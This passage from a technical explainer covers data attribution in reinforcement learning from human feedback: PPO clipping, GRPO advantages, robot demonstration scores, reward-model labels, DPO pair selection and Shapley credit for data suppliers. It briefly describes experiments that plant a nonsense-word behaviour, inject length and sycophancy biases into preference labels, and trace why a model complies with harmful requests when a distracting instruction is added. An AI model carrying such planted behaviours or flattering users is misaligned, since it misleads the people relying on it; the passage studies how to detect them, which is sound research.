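Nautiyal found some evidence that averaging over tokens matters for attribution. The planted behaviour was to produce a particular nonsense word. In all three training runs, the gradient from this word's tokens had a cosine similarity between 0.11 and 0.30 with the target gradient (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation). This signal was no longer reliable in the gradients of whole responses, because the word made up only a small part of each response and the rest of the text dominated the gradient.

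### How clipping removes a sample's gradient

Sampling is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates with the same batch of rollouts. The policy that it is updating then differs from the policy that produced them. PPO measures the difference with the ratio r = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x), where π_old is the policy at the start of the round. Language models have a separate ratio for each token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average over the batch of

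min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. The suggested ε of 0.2 gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

At the start of a round, every ratio is 1 and the gradient of this expression is A ∇ log π, as in the policy gradient. Suppose the first few updates raise a response's probability from 10 to 13 per cent, so its ratio is now 1.3. If its advantage is 1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the smaller is 1.2. Small changes to the parameters don't affect this number, so the sample's gradient is zero.

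| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient stays | Gradient stays | Gradient is zero |
| Negative advantage | Gradient is zero | Gradient stays | Gradient stays |

Clipping removes a response's gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction set by the sign of its advantage. If a response with a positive advantage has become much less likely, its gradient stays, and training can make it more likely again.

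A response whose gradient is zero late in a round may still have caused most of the change in the earlier updates. TracIn would count those updates, but a method that uses only the gradient at the end of the round would miss them. Other samples can also cause a response to be clipped. If two responses share an opening phrase, training on one can push the other's ratios past 1.2. Deleting the first response would then restore part of the second one's gradient, an effect that isn't visible in either response's own gradient.

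Clipping also puts a kink in the objective, like the one in the hinge loss that made Koh and Liang's influence function overestimate effects. A linear approximation made on one side of the kink can be badly wrong on the other. How often this matters depends on the training settings. *DeepSeekMath* updated the policy only once per batch of rollouts, so all the ratios were 1 and clipping never removed a gradient.

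### Responses graded against each other

GRPO doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and calculates each advantage from the rewards of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁, …, R_G) / standard deviation of R₁, …, R_G

Suppose one of eight responses is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong response has −0.38. These advantages use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of responses when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by one less would give 2.47 for the correct response.

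If we delete one of the wrong responses, the correct one's advantage falls to 2.45, even though its text and its reward are the same as before. Deleting the correct response has a much larger effect. The other seven then have identical rewards, every numerator is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero in this case. To avoid dividing by zero, implementations can add a small constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.)

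Supervised attribution assumes that the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each example, so deleting an example removes its term and leaves the others unchanged. We can see how far this assumption fails in GRPO by calculating the first update to the earlier one-logit policy from the group of eight.

The correct response pushes the logit up by 0.298, and each wrong response adds 0.005, because making a wrong response less likely makes the correct one more likely. The total is 0.331. The correct response's gradient accounts for 90 per cent of this update, but removing that response eliminates the update entirely. Removing a wrong response can raise or lower the update, depending on the divisor. If we recalculate the update for the remaining seven responses and divide by seven, it rises to 0.350. If we still divide by eight, it falls to 0.306, a loss about five times the 0.005 that the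 response's own gradient contributed.

Larger groups weaken some of this coupling. When only one response in a group is correct, deleting a wrong response reduces the correct one's advantage by 18 per cent in a group of four, the size Nautiyal used, and by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. But at any group size, deleting the only correct response cancels the gradients of all the others.

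The standard deviation also makes the size of a gradient depend on how difficult the prompt is for the policy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, advantages are larger when nearly all responses to a prompt are correct or nearly all are wrong. A correct response has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but 1 if half the group is correct.

A group whose responses all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient, and such groups can be common. Our policy would produce eight bad responses in 43 per cent of its groups. This helps to explain why Nautiyal could find many of the relevant training steps just by ranking steps by gradient size. Normalisation gives every group with varied rewards an update of roughly similar scale, so the total gradient in a step mostly reflects how many of its groups had varied rewards. The experiment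 planted the behaviour by adding a bonus to the rewards of some responses, which itself made the rewards vary. Large gradients therefore coincided with the planted data, even though gradient size did not indicate which behaviour the model was learning.

The complete objective adds a second connection between responses. *DeepSeekMath* maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KLᵢₜ ]

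where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and t runs over these tokens. The last term penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, a group with equal rewards can still change the policy by pulling it back towards the reference model. Nautiyal's implementation leaves the penalty out.

This version divides each response's total by its own length. *PrAg-PO* (2026) uses a variant, common in reinforcement learning libraries, that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Suppose seven responses have 100 tokens each and the eighth has 900. Every token then has a weight of 1/1,600. Removing the long response raises the weight of each remaining token to 1/700, more than double, and also changes the advantages.

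### A loss that doesn't measure performance

In supervised learning, the training loss can also serve as the target function when computed on held-out examples. Reinforcement learning programs also minimise a "loss", which in the simplest case is −A log π_θ(y | x) averaged over the sampled responses. Its gradient at the current parameters is the negative of the policy gradient, but its value doesn't indicate how good the policy is.

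OpenAI warns that the loss's connection to performance ends after the first update, and that the loss can fall to minus infinity while the policy gets much worse. For instance, in the bank example, a curt refusal with an advantage of −0.6 adds 0.6 log π to the loss, a term that falls without limit as the refusal's probability approaches zero. The loss falls just as much whether that probability goes to a polite refusal or to a plan for the robbery.

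Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks, making many updates on each batch without clipping or any other restraint. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, these policies averaged −0.39, compared with 0.82 for policies trained with clipping at an ε of 0.2. The average was negative because of one task, in which training made the policy much worse than the random one it started from.

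The value of the GRPO objective does not measure how well the policy performs, even before the first update. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and all ratios are 1 at the start of a round, so apart from the penalty for drift, the objective is zero whether the policy solved one of eight problems or seven of them.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons why expected return, the obvious target for attribution, is hard to use. There is no fixed validation set, because the responses used to evaluate a policy depend on that policy, and the returns of individual rollouts are very noisy. They replace expected return with a more stable surrogate, calculated from the policy at the start of the round.

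### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Research on robots gives some idea of how much of the difficulty comes from the attribution target alone. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) studies robot policies that learn to reproduce people's actions by minimising a supervised loss on a fixed set of demonstrations. A policy can have a low imitation loss and still fail at the task, since success depends on many actions in a row. The attribution target is therefore expected return, where a successful episode counts as 1 and a failed one as −1.

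The ordinary influence function applies here. With the sign chosen so that positive means helpful, the score of a demonstration z is

−(1/n) ∇J(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

where n is the number of demonstrations and H is the curvature of the imitation loss. Nobody can compute ∇J directly, because it depends on the physics of the robot's surroundings. The formula for the policy gradient provides an estimate. Agia and colleagues run the trained policy several times and calculate how much each demonstration raised or lowered the log-probability of every action that the robot took. They then add up these effects, multiplying each by the return of the episode. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful episodes more likely and those in failed episodes less likely.

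Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports tests of this approach on real robots. One task was to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull appeared more often with a white background. The policy learned to rely on the background and succeeded in 44 per cent of trials. After the team used the scores to choose demonstrations and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84 per cent. With only 25 trials per policy, these percentages are rough, but the gap is large. In simulated tasks, choosing demonstrations by these scores led to success rates at least as high as choosing them by a measure of their quality, even though people rated the demonstrations chosen by score lower in quality.

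In another task, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin, and in the rest it first lifted the bin into a better position. The team then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. The scores still identified the sliding demonstrations as harmful, and the retrained policies succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials.

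This result depended on counting a failure as −1. If failures had counted as 0, every term in the estimate would have been zero, and all the demonstrations would have received the same score. Averaged over many rollouts, both ways of counting produce the same ranking. With a few dozen rollouts, the choice determines whether the demonstrations can be ranked at all, much as the choice of baseline mattered for the bad response in our example.

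The sampling noise was manageable for choosing demonstrations, which requires only that most of the helpful ones rank above the harmful ones. Agia found that the ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts in two simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 in a harder one with two robot arms. Estimating the size of each demonstration's effect would take more rollouts. Calculating the scores took about as much computing as training the policy, and adding them up ignores interactions between demonstrations.

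When a robot policy is trained only on demonstrations, its rollouts are used only to evaluate it. Deleting one demonstration leaves the others unchanged, so the leave-one-out effect has its usual meaning. In RLHF, the policy also learns from its rollouts, so deleting one training example can change the data it later trains on.

### Data that change with the policy

Suppose the one-logit policy continues to a second round. With a learning rate of 1 and a single update, the group with one correct response raised the logit by 0.331, which increases the probability of a correct response from 10 to 13.4 per cent. The next group of eight now has a 68 per cent chance of containing at least one correct response. If we had deleted the correct response in the first round, the policy would not have changed, and the chance would still be 57 per cent. The deletion therefore also makes the policy less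 likely to learn anything in the second round.

The methods for fixed examples can't detect how an example affects later batches, because even SGD-influence keeps those batches from the original run. Hu and colleagues warn that errors from ignoring this effect could grow exponentially over rounds. They also note that gradients can't pass through sampling in the usual way, because a small change to the parameters either produces a different response or leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by differentiating the probabilities of later rollouts, which change smoothly with the parameters.

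*DeepSeekMath* provides indirect evidence of how much the changing data matter in practice. It compares two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One used only solutions from the model as it was before this training, while the other used solutions from the current policy, so the data changed as the model learned. The two did about equally well at first, when the policy was still close to its starting point, but the second was clearly better later on. This suggests that ignoring the change in the data may do little harm over a few rounds and more over a long run, although the experiment didn't delete any individual responses.

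The table lists the assumption of supervised attribution that each feature of reinforcement learning breaks.

| Feature of reinforcement learning | Assumption that it breaks |
|---|---|
| The objective averages over the policy's own samples | We can compute the gradients of the data and the target exactly |
| An estimated advantage sets the sign and size of the gradient | An example's label determines which way it pushes the model |
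| All tokens in a response share one return | Each token has its own label |
| Clipping | The loss is smooth, and an example's gradient doesn't vanish because of other examples |
| GRPO compares responses within a group | The loss is a sum of separate terms, one per example |
| The training loss doesn't measure performance | The loss on held-out data can serve as the target |
| The policy generates the later data | Deleting an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged |

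The influence function's requirement that the model be at a minimum of the loss also fails, because the loss changes with every new batch of rollouts. TracIn doesn't require a minimum, and the rollouts are fixed within a single round.

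## How is influence traced back to human preference labels?

The influence function applies to a reward model as it does to any supervised model, with the same reservations about large networks. The developer trains the reward model by minimising an ordinary loss on a fixed list of labelled preference pairs. The model does not generate any of its training data, and deleting one pair leaves the others unchanged.

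### What one label does to a reward model

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, y⁺ the response that the label prefers and y⁻ the rejected one. The margin is the gap between their scores:

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The model's probability for the label is σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss on the pair is −log σ(m). Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters gives

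∇ℓ = −(1 − σ(m)) [∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)]

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front, one minus the model's probability for the label, weights the pair.

| Margin | Model's probability for the label | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose a labeler clicks the wrong button on a pair that the model would otherwise judge correctly by a margin of 3. This swaps the preferred and rejected responses, so the margin becomes −3. The pair's gradient now points the opposite way and is 20 times as large. If the validation pairs have correct labels and involve similar judgements, the pair's influence score becomes strongly negative.

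A wrong label doesn't always give a pair a large weight in the gradient. When the model's margin on a pair is near 0, flipping the label reverses the gradient but hardly changes its size. A correct label also gets a large weight if the model ranks the pair incorrectly, so the weight alone can't separate errors from useful hard cases. And a model that trains on the same pairs for long enough may memorise the wrong label, after which the weight shrinks again.

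### When most of the labels lean the same way

A bias that many labelers share is harder to find. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, it was labelled the better one 65.5 per cent of the time.

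Suppose a reward model can learn only a bonus for lists, and 65.5 per cent of its training labels favour a list over plain prose. Training sets the bonus to 0.64, which makes the predicted probability match that share. A label that favours the list then has a weight of 0.345, and one that favours plain prose has a weight of 0.655, so the labels that go against the bias look like outliers.

Which labels the influence scores mark as biased depends on the choice of validation pairs. If these come from the same labelers as the training pairs, the scores don't help identify biased labels. At a bonus of 0.64, the pushes from labels that favour lists and labels that favour prose cancel out on average in both sets, so the target gradient is zero and every training pair gets a score of zero. If the validation set contains only pairs in which the prose response won, its gradient pushes the bonus down,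 so labels that favour lists get negative scores and those that favour prose get positive ones.

A preference that reward models share with people may also be legitimate. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature and compared reward models' choices with the majority view of three people. The models disagreed with the majority on only about 15 per cent of pairs that differed in list formatting, but on more than half of those that differed in jargon. The training labels had favoured jargon only slightly, 54.4 per cent of the time. To reduce the biases, the team added new pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature lost, rather than searching for bad labels. This reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

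### Searching Anthropic's data for biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can find labels with a known bias. They fine-tuned the open model Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so each gradient had 42 million entries instead of 8 billion.

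Even 42 million entries rule out an exact curvature matrix. They started from DataInf, an existing method that swaps the order of two operations. Let v be the gradient of one pair, written as a column, and λ the damping constant. The matrix to invert is the average of vvᵀ + λI over all pairs. DataInf inverts the matrix of each pair separately and averages the inverses:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ [ I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv) ]

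Each term has this simple form because vvᵀ is built from a single vector. Multiplying the formula by a gradient requires only dot products. The shortcut can be inaccurate, though. For example, with one parameter, two pairs whose gradients are 1 and 3, and λ = 1, the inverse of the average is 1/6, or about 0.17, but the shortcut averages the inverses ½ and ⅒ and gives 0.3.

DataInf must store or recompute every gradient, and storing 100,000 of them would take 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues therefore compress each gradient with a form of random projection. They shuffle its entries, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, and sum the results within 65,536 equal-sized bins, using the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. This reduces storage to 24 gigabytes. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the scores then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf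 without compression. The compressed and uncompressed scores had a correlation above 0.9. Neither set of scores can easily be compared with exact influence at this scale, so the evidence for the method comes from what it finds.

To inject a length bias, the team took a fifth of the training pairs and labelled the longer response in each as preferred, which flipped 6.56 per cent of all training labels. To inject sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, they had two language models rate each response from 1 to 5. They then flipped the label if the preferred response was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17 per cent of labels. The ratings are a rough guide, since their correlation with human ratings was 0.56 on 100 responses, compared with 0.62 between two of the researchers.

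The validation sets came from Anthropic's held-out pairs. The length set contains the 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was preferred, and the sycophancy set contains 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response was preferred.

The table gives each detector's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

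| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of its prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Confidence is essentially the weight from the Bradley–Terry gradient, so its low score shows that most of the information is in the gradient's direction. The team also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false alarm rate, the influence scores found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 per cent for length and 14.8 per cent for sycophancy. Both models date from 2024, and a current one might do better.

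An AUC of 0.8 still means many false alarms when biased labels are rare. To catch 80 per cent of the 984 labels flipped for length, the detector also has to flag a third of the unflipped ones. About 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs are then flipped, or one in seven. For sycophancy, one in sixteen flagged pairs is flipped. Some of the false alarms may be real errors by Anthropic's crowdworkers, so the team also ran the method on the original labels. Four annotators, two of them from the team, judged the pairs without seeing the labels. For length, 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs were mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The gap was smaller for sycophancy, with 55 mislabelled among the most suspicious pairs and 33 among the random ones.

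The results depended on which pairs were in the validation set, as the argument about lists suggests. When the team used pairs in which the *longer* response had won, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the flipped labels now looked helpful. The size of the set mattered less, since about 50 pairs were enough to detect length bias and 100 to detect sycophancy. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC was 0.620. A developer therefore needs few trusted labels, but they should resemble the training data and be free of the bias in question.

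### Flipping the suspicious labels back

Min and colleagues then reversed the labels with the worst scores and retrained the reward model.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy where the shorter response should win | Accuracy where the longer response should win |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the injected bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| None, with the original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

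Reversing as many labels as the team had flipped roughly restored the accuracy of a model trained on the original labels. Reversing 50% more labels than that raised accuracy above that model's on pairs with a short preferred response, but left it even further below on pairs with a long one. The method may have also removed a bias towards length in Anthropic's data, as the team suggests, or it may have begun to introduce a bias towards brevity.

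Overall accuracy is also strangely low. All four models fall slightly below 50 per cent on the complete validation set when the two columns are weighted by the number of pairs. A public reward model that Li and colleagues used, trained on a different selection of Anthropic's data, reached 69 per cent on held-out pairs. The length experiment therefore shows that influence scores can shift a reward model's preference in a chosen direction, but it is weaker evidence that they produce a better reward model.

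### Helping Bob label like Alice

Influence scores could also help labelers improve. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who has time to label only 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Each response has human ratings from HelpSteer2 for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Both labelers prefer the response with the higher weighted total, but their weights differ. Alice's, in the same order, are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she counts verbosity against a response. One of the five versions of Bob uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he rewards long and complex answers. The five versions agreed with Alice on about 73 per cent of labels.

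The team trained a reward model on Bob's labels, scored each label by its effect on the loss for Alice's pairs, and split the labels into a better-scoring half and a worse-scoring half. A linear classifier then learned to tell the halves apart from the difference between the winner's and the loser's four scores, and its weights became Bob's new labelling strategy. For example, if Bob's harmful labels tend to have verbose winners, the classifier gives verbosity a low weight.

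Agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 per cent, and the accuracy of the reward model by 2.2 per cent. Using distances between the model's internal activations instead of influence scores made Bob's labels worse. However, Alice and Bob were both simulated. Bob adopted the classifier's weights exactly, and he and Alice saw the same correctness and verbosity scores for every response. Real labelers may disagree about whether an answer is correct. They would also need to learn from a few examples, because nobody could take in all 8,218 scores. The experiment shows that the scores contain information about how Bob's priorities differ from Alice's, but it doesn't show that people could use that information.

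### Deleting the worst tenth

Developers can also delete pairs with low scores. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried this on pairs of summaries from a public OpenAI dataset. To save computing time, they kept about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and left out the original posts, so the reward model scored each summary without access to its source. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with LoRA and computed influence on 100 validation pairs.

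They used the conjugate gradient method instead of DataInf. It computes the product of the inverse curvature matrix and the validation gradient g by solving (H + λI)x = g, improving a guess at x step by step. Like Koh and Liang's approximation, this doesn't require forming the matrix. It doesn't swap the order of averaging and inversion as DataInf does, but it needs a separate run for each of the 100 validation pairs.

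Deleting the worst 10 per cent of pairs and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5 per cent compared with training on all pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 3 percentage points, and the researchers say the gain is not statistically significant. They also cite an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of preference data is noisy. If that holds for these summaries, either most of the noise does little harm to the reward model or the scoring method failed to detect much of it.

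The study compared influence scores with plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature matrix. Deleting the pairs with the lowest gradient similarity did about as well as deleting pairs at random. Deleting the 30 per cent with the highest similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the 30 per cent with the highest influence scores left it with 56 per cent accuracy. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for recognising harmful pairs than helpful ones. But the two methods agreed strongly on which pairs were worst, so noise may explain part of the difference in how well they identified harmful pairs.

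### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. An influence score can therefore connect a label directly to the language model that people will use. To derive the loss, we start from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a given reward function, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) gives the best possible policy in closed form:

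π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin:

m = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The DPO loss is −log σ(m), the Bradley–Terry loss with this margin. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, the gradient of the loss is

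∇ℓ = −β (1 − σ(m)) (g⁺ − g⁻)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, insert this into the influence function. Like many others, they replace the curvature matrix with the identity, which leaves a dot product between the gradients of the training pair and the validation pairs v:

score = β² (1 − σ(m)) (g⁺ − g⁻) · average over v of (1 − σ(mᵥ)) (gᵥ⁺ − gᵥ⁻)

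A pair scores highly if the model hasn't yet learned it and if learning it would also raise the preferred responses in the validation set over the rejected ones. The weight separates pairs less sharply at first than in a trained reward model. When DPO starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, a β of 0.1 gives a margin of only 0.14 and a weight of 0.47. (Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the margins of long responses can grow much larger.)

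### Why the highest scores were not the best

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 pairs and scored these pairs against 3,000 others. They split the training pairs into thirds by score, continued training on each third separately, and monitored 300 test pairs. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI model's ratings.

The lowest third raised the test loss, as expected. The highest third lowered it at first and then raised it, even though the average margin kept growing. The model was increasing its margins on a few pairs, where this no longer reduced the loss much, while getting worse on many others. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily.

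The team's explanation is that annotators are subjective, so the validation gradient only roughly represents what people want, and the highest-scoring pairs overfit to it. This is plausible, although the labels here came from an AI model's ratings. Leaving out the curvature matrix may also have contributed. A plain dot product gives higher scores to pairs with large gradients, and a group of pairs that all push in the same direction can overshoot in a way that can't be predicted from their individual scores.

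Scoring 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours for a model with 1 billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradients with two quantities that need only the probabilities of the responses. The first is the margin m. For the second, they train a copy of the model on the validation pairs and measure how much the loss on each training pair falls. This approximates the influence score because training on the validation pairs moves the parameters against the validation gradient, so the fall in loss is roughly proportional to the dot product of the validation gradient and the training pair's gradient. Computing both quantities took about five minutes. They keep a pair if both values fall in the middle of their ranges.

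For Llama-3.1-8B, this rule kept 64 per cent of the training data. An AI judge compared each trained model with the model from the demonstration stage on four sets of prompts. The model trained on the selected pairs won 86.6 per cent of comparisons on average, against 77.8 per cent for training on all pairs and 75.0 per cent for a random selection of the same size. For Qwen3-8B, the gain over all pairs was about 7 percentage points. On a model small enough to compute the exact scores, keeping the middle range of those scores worked about as well as the shortcut.

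These gains are much larger than those Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found, but they don't confirm that any individual score measures how much its pair helps, because the rule discards pairs with high scores as well as low ones. Many of the discarded pairs were still useful. Llama-3.1-8B trained on these alone beat the demonstration-stage model in 61 to 64 per cent of comparisons on three of the prompt sets. The selections for related models overlapped more than those for models from different families, so a dataset filtered for one model may suit another less well.

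The cost of gradients also depends heavily on the implementation. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies why OLMo 2 7B, an open model, complies with a harmful request if the user adds a distracting instruction. LESS, an efficient gradient method, took 128 hours on one processor and cost about $320 to rank all 378,341 of the model's DPO pairs. The study's probe-based method took 12 hours and cost about $30, while having a language model judge every pair cost $500. To test the effect on the finished policy, the experiments modify the training data according to the rankings and repeat the DPO stage. This test is fairly simple with DPO because the rest of the data stays fixed.

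### Separate scores for separate stages

Li and colleagues wanted to know which of Anthropic's pairs had made their models more biased or less truthful. For each training stage, they collected the model's answers to test prompts before and after the stage, and treated the later answer as the preferred one. A training example gets a high score if it pushed the model towards the observed change. The score uses the cross-entropy loss for the demonstration stage, the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model and the DPO loss for DPO. They approximated the curvature with DataInf, as Min's study did.

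The scores mostly matched intuition for examples the researchers had picked out as probably harmful. The average scores also roughly followed the benchmark changes, which Li and colleagues see as support for the method. This is weak support because they built the target from those changes. They suggest using the scores to prune the data, but don't report removing examples and retraining. They also argue that the approximation is theoretically sound because the losses are convex. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the margin, but generally not in a network's parameters, because the margin is a complicated function of them.

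For PPO, the reward model is used as a proxy for the policy, so the scores depend on the assumption that maximising reward caused the change in the answers. But the policy may have changed for other reasons, such as the drift penalty or the limited number of training rounds.

### From the label to the final policy

To follow a label all the way, let ψ be the parameters of the reward model. Deleting pair z from its n training pairs shifts them by

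Δψ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The score of any response then changes by

Δr(x, y) ≈ ∇r(x, y) · Δψ

If reinforcement learning reached the best possible policy, the closed form used for DPO would complete the calculation. Suppose the target is the average of some quantity h(y) over the policy's responses, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the closed form gives, for each prompt,

change in the target ≈ (1/β) × covariance of h(y) and Δr(x, y) under the policy

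Suppose the chatbot refuses the bank request 70 per cent of the time, and deleting a group of labels lowers the reward for refusing by 0.05 relative to complying. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of refusing fall by 0.5, and the refusal rate drops to 59 per cent. With β = 0.02, the log-odds fall by 2.5, and the rate drops to 16 per cent. The reward model changes by the same amount in both cases, so a score that measures only that change can't predict the effect on the policy.

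The formula also shows when a label influences the reward model but not the policy. If deleting the label lowers the reward of every response to a prompt equally, the covariance is zero and the policy stays the same. The policy also stays the same if the deletion changes only the rewards of responses it never produces, though those responses may still appear in validation pairs and count towards the reward-model score.

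Actual training stops well before the best possible policy, so we have to follow it round by round. Let u(θ, ψ) be the average policy gradient for a policy with parameters θ, and δₜ the difference that the deletion has made to the policy by round t. Ignoring clipping and the normalisation of advantages, we get

δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ + η (∂u/∂θ) δₜ + η E[Δr(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The last term is an ordinary policy gradient with the *change* in reward in place of the reward. In the first round δ is zero, so this is the only term, and estimating it by rescoring that round's rollouts looks feasible with existing methods. From the second round on, the middle term matters too, because a different policy would respond differently to the same rollouts and would also sample different ones. If the developer also collects new preference pairs from the updated policy, as Anthropic did, the deletion changes later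 labels as well.

Existing work covers separate parts of this chain. Min and colleagues trace influence only as far as the reward model's validation loss. Hu and colleagues take the rewards as given and describe the selection of preference data as "orthogonal" to their work. Their scores can flag a rollout whose reward was wrong but can't identify the labels responsible. DPO avoids this gap because it uses neither a reward model nor rollouts. A brief search of preprints found no method that traces influence through the whole chain for RLHF with a separate reward model, although one may exist.

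Without an attribution method, a developer has to delete a label, retrain the reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning to measure the label's effect on the final policy. As with supervised models, noise would probably hide the effect of a single label. The developer could in this way measure the effect of a large group of labels, such as all those from one supplier, but dividing the credit among suppliers would require many more runs.

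## How can credit be divided among the suppliers of preference data?

Suppose a developer buys preference pairs from three suppliers, A, B and C, and wants to pay each according to what its data contributed. A and B asked similar people about similar responses, so their datasets are near-duplicates, while C covers different prompts. The developer trains a model on every combination of the three datasets and measures how much each model improves on the starting model.

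| Data | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Leave-one-out effects are a poor basis for payment here. Removing A's data lowers the improvement only from 8 to 7, because B's data provide much of the same information. A and B therefore get 1 each, and C gets 3. These payments add up to 5, so nobody gets credit for the other 3 units. C also gets three times as much as A, although A's data alone produce twice as much improvement as C's. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) notes that two sellers with identical data would each get nothing.

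### Averaging over every order of arrival

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, fixes this by treating the suppliers as if they arrived one at a time. It credits each supplier with the improvement its data bring on arrival, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
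| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 8/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |

A and B now share the credit for what they have in common. C gets as much as they do because its data add more to theirs than they achieve alone. For n suppliers, let v(S) be the improvement from training on a subset S of them. The Shapley value of supplier i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

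where the sum runs over every subset without i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

This is the only formula that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the total improvement.
- *Symmetry*: two suppliers that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- *Null player*: a supplier that adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
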